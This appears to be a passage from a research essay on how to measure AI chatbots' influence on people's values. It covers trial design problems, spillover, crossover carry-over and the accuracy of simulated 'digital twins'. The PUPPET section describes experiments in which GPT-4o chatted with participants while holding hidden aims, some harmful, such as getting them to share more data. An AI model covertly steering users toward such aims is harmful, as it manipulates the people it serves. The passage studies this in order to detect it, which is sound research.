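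If members of the control group use AI anyway, the trial will underestimate its effect. Suppose discussing the question with a chatbot raises people's rating by 0.4 points, and that 95 percent of the AI group and 45 percent of the control group do so. The groups will then differ by only 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.2 points. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in ratings by the difference in use:

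0.2 / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.4.

This method works if the assignment affects people's values only by changing whether they use a chatbot, and if it leads nobody to do the opposite of what the researchers asked. Researchers also need an accurate record of who used one, which is difficult to get when participants can open a chatbot on their phones. Even then, the result describes only the people whose use depended on their assignment. It excludes those who would have used a chatbot regardless, who may be the people chatbots influence most.

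Past AI use causes a different problem. Ana's rating of 3 before the conversation might already reflect two years of chatbot answers, and without them she might have started at 2. Random assignment would still give a sound estimate of what further use adds, because both groups would have similar histories on average, but it would not show where participants would have started without AI. The experiment on X's feed algorithm suggests that telling the control group to stop using AI wouldn't show this either. If AI had already moved most participants about as far as it could, a new trial might find no effect even though the total effect was large.

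### Influence that spreads

Comparisons between groups usually assume that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Suppose Ana is in the AI group and her friend Ben is in the control group. If the chatbot persuades Ana and she persuades Ben, his answers no longer show what people think without AI. If the AI moves its users by 0.4 points and their friends in the control group by 0.1, the measured difference is only 0.3, although the total influence is larger than 0.4.

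People do adjust to one another. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reused data from 341 people who rated political claims, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. The further the others' average was from someone's rating, the more that person tended to move towards it, with a correlation of about 0.32. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high ratings would usually be above the others' average.

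Researchers can limit spillover by assigning whole schools or towns instead of individuals. They can also measure it by giving the AI to few people in some towns and many in others, then comparing the people without it across the two groups of towns. Both designs need more participants because people in the same town resemble one another. If a trial has 100 people per town and the correlation between their answers is only 0.02, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3.

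Assigning AI to some towns and not others fails when its influence spreads beyond the towns that have it. If journalists, teachers and scriptwriters all consult the same few chatbots, people everywhere will encounter the results. A trial that compared towns would then miss any effect the AI had on all of them.

### Comparing Ana with herself

In a crossover design, each participant experiences both conditions in random order. Ana might reflect with a chatbot for a month and then alone for a month, while Ben does the reverse. Drug researchers like this design because it compares each patient with herself. Holland set out two assumptions that would make such a comparison valid for one person: the person's response doesn't depend on when she receives a treatment, and the first treatment's effect has disappeared before the second begins.

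The second assumption is the difficult one for values. Suppose the AI raises people's ratings by 0.4 points and 0.3 of this remains during the following month alone. People who used the AI second show the full difference of 0.4 between their two months. People who used it first show a difference of only 0.1, because their month alone still contains most of the effect. The average is 0.25. In general,

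estimated effect = true effect − (carry-over / 2).

Doctors deal with carry-over by waiting until the first drug has left the body. A chatbot's effect could also fade during a wait, but then it would not have been a lasting change in values. A crossover trial therefore works for temporary shifts, such as the one Rahman and colleagues found, but not for the lasting ones that matter most here. Researchers can use only the first month's data, but the study is then an ordinary two-group trial.

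Having Ana discuss one question with the AI and think about another alone would reduce carry-over. This works well for attitudes to separate issues, but less well for values. If discussing foreign aid made Ana care more about strangers, for example, that could also affect what she concluded about refugees on her own.

### Waiting lists, old surveys and people who abstain

Many companies and schools introduce new technology gradually. If they chose the order at random, the people still waiting would form a control group, and nobody would have to go without the AI permanently. But the comparison ends when the last group gets access. If that happens after a year, the trial can't show what AI does over ten years.

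Researchers also need a comparison group that hasn't started using the AI, because it may still be changing the values of people who started earlier. Suppose one group starts in January and another in July, and the AI raises the July group's rating by 0.2 points in its first month. If it is still raising the January group's rating by 0.05 points a month, using the January group as the control would give an estimate of 0.15 instead of 0.2. Even among people who haven't started yet, some may be using a different chatbot while they wait.

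Surveys from before chatbots became common record people's values before chatbots could affect them. Researchers could extend the earlier trend and compare it with what people say now. If average concern for strangers had risen by 0.02 points a year until 2022, it would be expected to rise another 0.08 points by 2026. If it actually rose by 0.2, AI might explain the extra 0.12, but so might a war, a recession or a change in the trend. Comparing countries that adopted AI at different speeds would remove the effect of influences they all shared, but not of those that affected some more than others.

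People who choose not to use AI can still be studied, but they probably had different values to begin with. Someone who cares about tradition, for example, may avoid chatbots for that reason. Comparing how much users' and abstainers' values change, instead of the values themselves, removes fixed differences between the groups but not differences in how their values were already changing. AI may also influence abstainers indirectly through friends who use it, and some age groups may soon have too few abstainers to study.

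### Simulated individuals

A researcher could also build a model of Ana and use it to predict what she would have thought. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a researcher can observe a simulated survey respondent both with and without a treatment, which is impossible with a real person. The individual effect is then the difference between the two outputs. A model of Ana could supply both V(AI) and V(b), but someone would still have to show that these outputs matched her. Nobody can check this for her individual effect, because that would require observing both of her real outcomes.

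Researchers can check how well a model predicts people's fixed answers, how people change under one condition, and the average effect of a treatment on a group. The best results so far are for fixed answers. In a revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for two hours about their life and views, and also completed surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then used each participant's interview and survey answers to predict their answers to 150 other questions on topics such as politics, religion and family.

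The simulations matched 72.8 percent of people's answers. Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched 79.5 percent of their earlier answers. The simulations thus closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. In games played for real money, the simulations predicted choices no better than the sample average did.

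In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report poorer results with "digital twins", their term for models of particular people. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested the twins on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. The average correlation between people's responses and their twins' was 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model without personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

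A twin can therefore be fairly accurate without capturing much about its person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to what people in general would answer. Park and colleagues found more individuality. Their richest simulations agreed with the person they represented 73 percent of the time, and with a simulation that had no personal information 64 percent of the time. The two studies used different models, inputs and questions, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Peng and colleagues also tried models newer than GPT-4.1, but the results improved little.

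### Predicting change

Estimating V(b) means predicting how Ana would have changed, and a model that predicts her current answers well may predict her changes poorly. If most people hardly change, a model can achieve a low error by predicting that nobody will. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, 2026) reports that twins reproduced how opinions about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election developed on social networks, with less than half the individual error of the best classical model. This is encouraging, but comparing the twins with a forecast of no change would be more informative.

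Language models have been tested on something close to predicting the unassisted course. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, by Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), used a survey of the same Americans, conducted six times between 1986 and 2019, before chatbots were common. The models received people's earlier answers and had to predict their 2019 answers. Larger models did much better on most tasks of predicting opinions or behavior, but only slightly better on this one. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better, though the small gains from size are a reason to doubt it.

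Proma and colleagues tested twins on short-term change. They gave 12 models the demographics and personality scores of the 341 people who had rated political claims, then showed the models the ratings by others that those people had seen. The twins' changes correlated only weakly with the people's and were larger on average. In 11 of the 12 models, the twins also followed the others' ratings more closely than the people did. If a twin of Ana did the same, it would exaggerate how much her friends would have influenced her. The twins were built from far less personal information than Park and colleagues' simulations, which may explain part of the failure.

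Simulating a group discussion has a similar problem. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) summarizes 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of views among human participants. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's typically move closer together. Such simulations would be a poor substitute for a baseline in which Ana talks the question over with other people.

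Average effects are a separate test of simulations. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with their simulations, the richest simulations ranked the effects almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, but overstated their size by a median factor of 4.9. Twins can also understate effects. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, mentioning hiring by algorithm in a company's job posting lowered people's ratings of the company's social interaction by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered their twins' ratings by only 0.09 points. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated effects by dividing them all by the same number.

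Making a model better at predicting people's answers may not make it better at estimating how an intervention changes them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behavior. Three models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating average effects were about twice as large (roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions). Across countries, the models' accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to their accuracy on effects (correlation of 0.10).

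When Li and Ji chose instructions that made the simulated answers more realistic, their estimates of the effects got worse in 8 of 9 cases. The simulations also tied people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in the standard simulations. A model with this flaw might correctly predict that Ana would come to care more about strangers but wrongly predict that she would donate. The three models were small and are now old, but the same test could detect this problem in newer ones.

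### PUPPET

PUPPET, the dataset in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, is for testing predictions of how people change while talking to an AI. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged 5 to 10 rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden aim. Some of these aims were beneficial, and others were harmful, such as getting participants to share more data.

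Four models predicted the second rating from the first rating and the conversation. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance and higher than for four earlier methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion. Most of those methods' scores had almost no relation to how much people's ratings changed, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14, so flagging manipulative wording would have revealed little about its effect.

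The predictions are still too imprecise to use for individuals. A forecast that gave everyone the average change would typically have been wrong by about 22 points, the standard deviation of people's changes. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, was typically wrong by 20. Adding people's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help.

PUPPET also tests predictions of V(AI), the half of the induced shift that researchers can observe by asking people, because everyone in the study talked to the AI. Nobody reflected alone, and participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could predict what Ana would have come to think by herself.

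| Study | Accuracy on fixed answers | Accuracy on change |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 72.8% of answers matched, compared with 79.5% for people's own retest | Ranked five average effects well but overstated them by a median factor of 4.9 |
| Peng and colleagues | Average correlation of 0.20 | Understated five of eight effects in an experiment on hiring |
| Proma and colleagues | Correlation of at most 0.31 | Weak correlation with individual changes |
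| Li and Ji | Similar to simple regressions | Errors on average effects about twice those of regressions |
| Shen and colleagues | Not tested | Correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with individual changes during AI use |

A better test would use the control group of a long randomized trial. Researchers can observe V(b) for its members, so they could have a model predict each member's final values from their first questionnaire and interview, then check every prediction. Because assignment is random, the model should predict the AI users' unobserved V(b) about as accurately. If its typical error in the control group were 0.6 points, an estimate that the AI had moved Ana by 1 point would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so she could have moved by 2 points or not at all.

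### What a larger budget could buy

With enough money, researchers could follow people's values for ten years, assign whole towns to the treatment or control group, give the control group the same amount of time to reflect, and interview every participant at the start. They could then estimate the average shift that AI induced relative to a baseline they had chosen in advance, and how that shift differed between kinds of people. Better models could reduce the error in estimates for individuals. But if Ana's unaided conclusion would have depended partly on which thought happened to come first, some of that error would remain with any model.

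Even with unlimited funding, researchers could not observe Ana's V(b), and they could find the exact share of people whose verdicts the AI changed only by making assumptions they can't test. They also could not observe how a whole society would have developed without AI, since there is no AI-free copy of it to compare. Comparing countries helps only to the extent that some of them remain unaffected by AI.

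Some evidence that researchers can collect now may not be available later. They can still find adults who have never discussed a moral question with a chatbot, then record those adults' values and randomly delay chatbot access for some of them. Once nearly everyone has used a chatbot, the only people who haven't will be young children, and their parents and teachers will have used AI.
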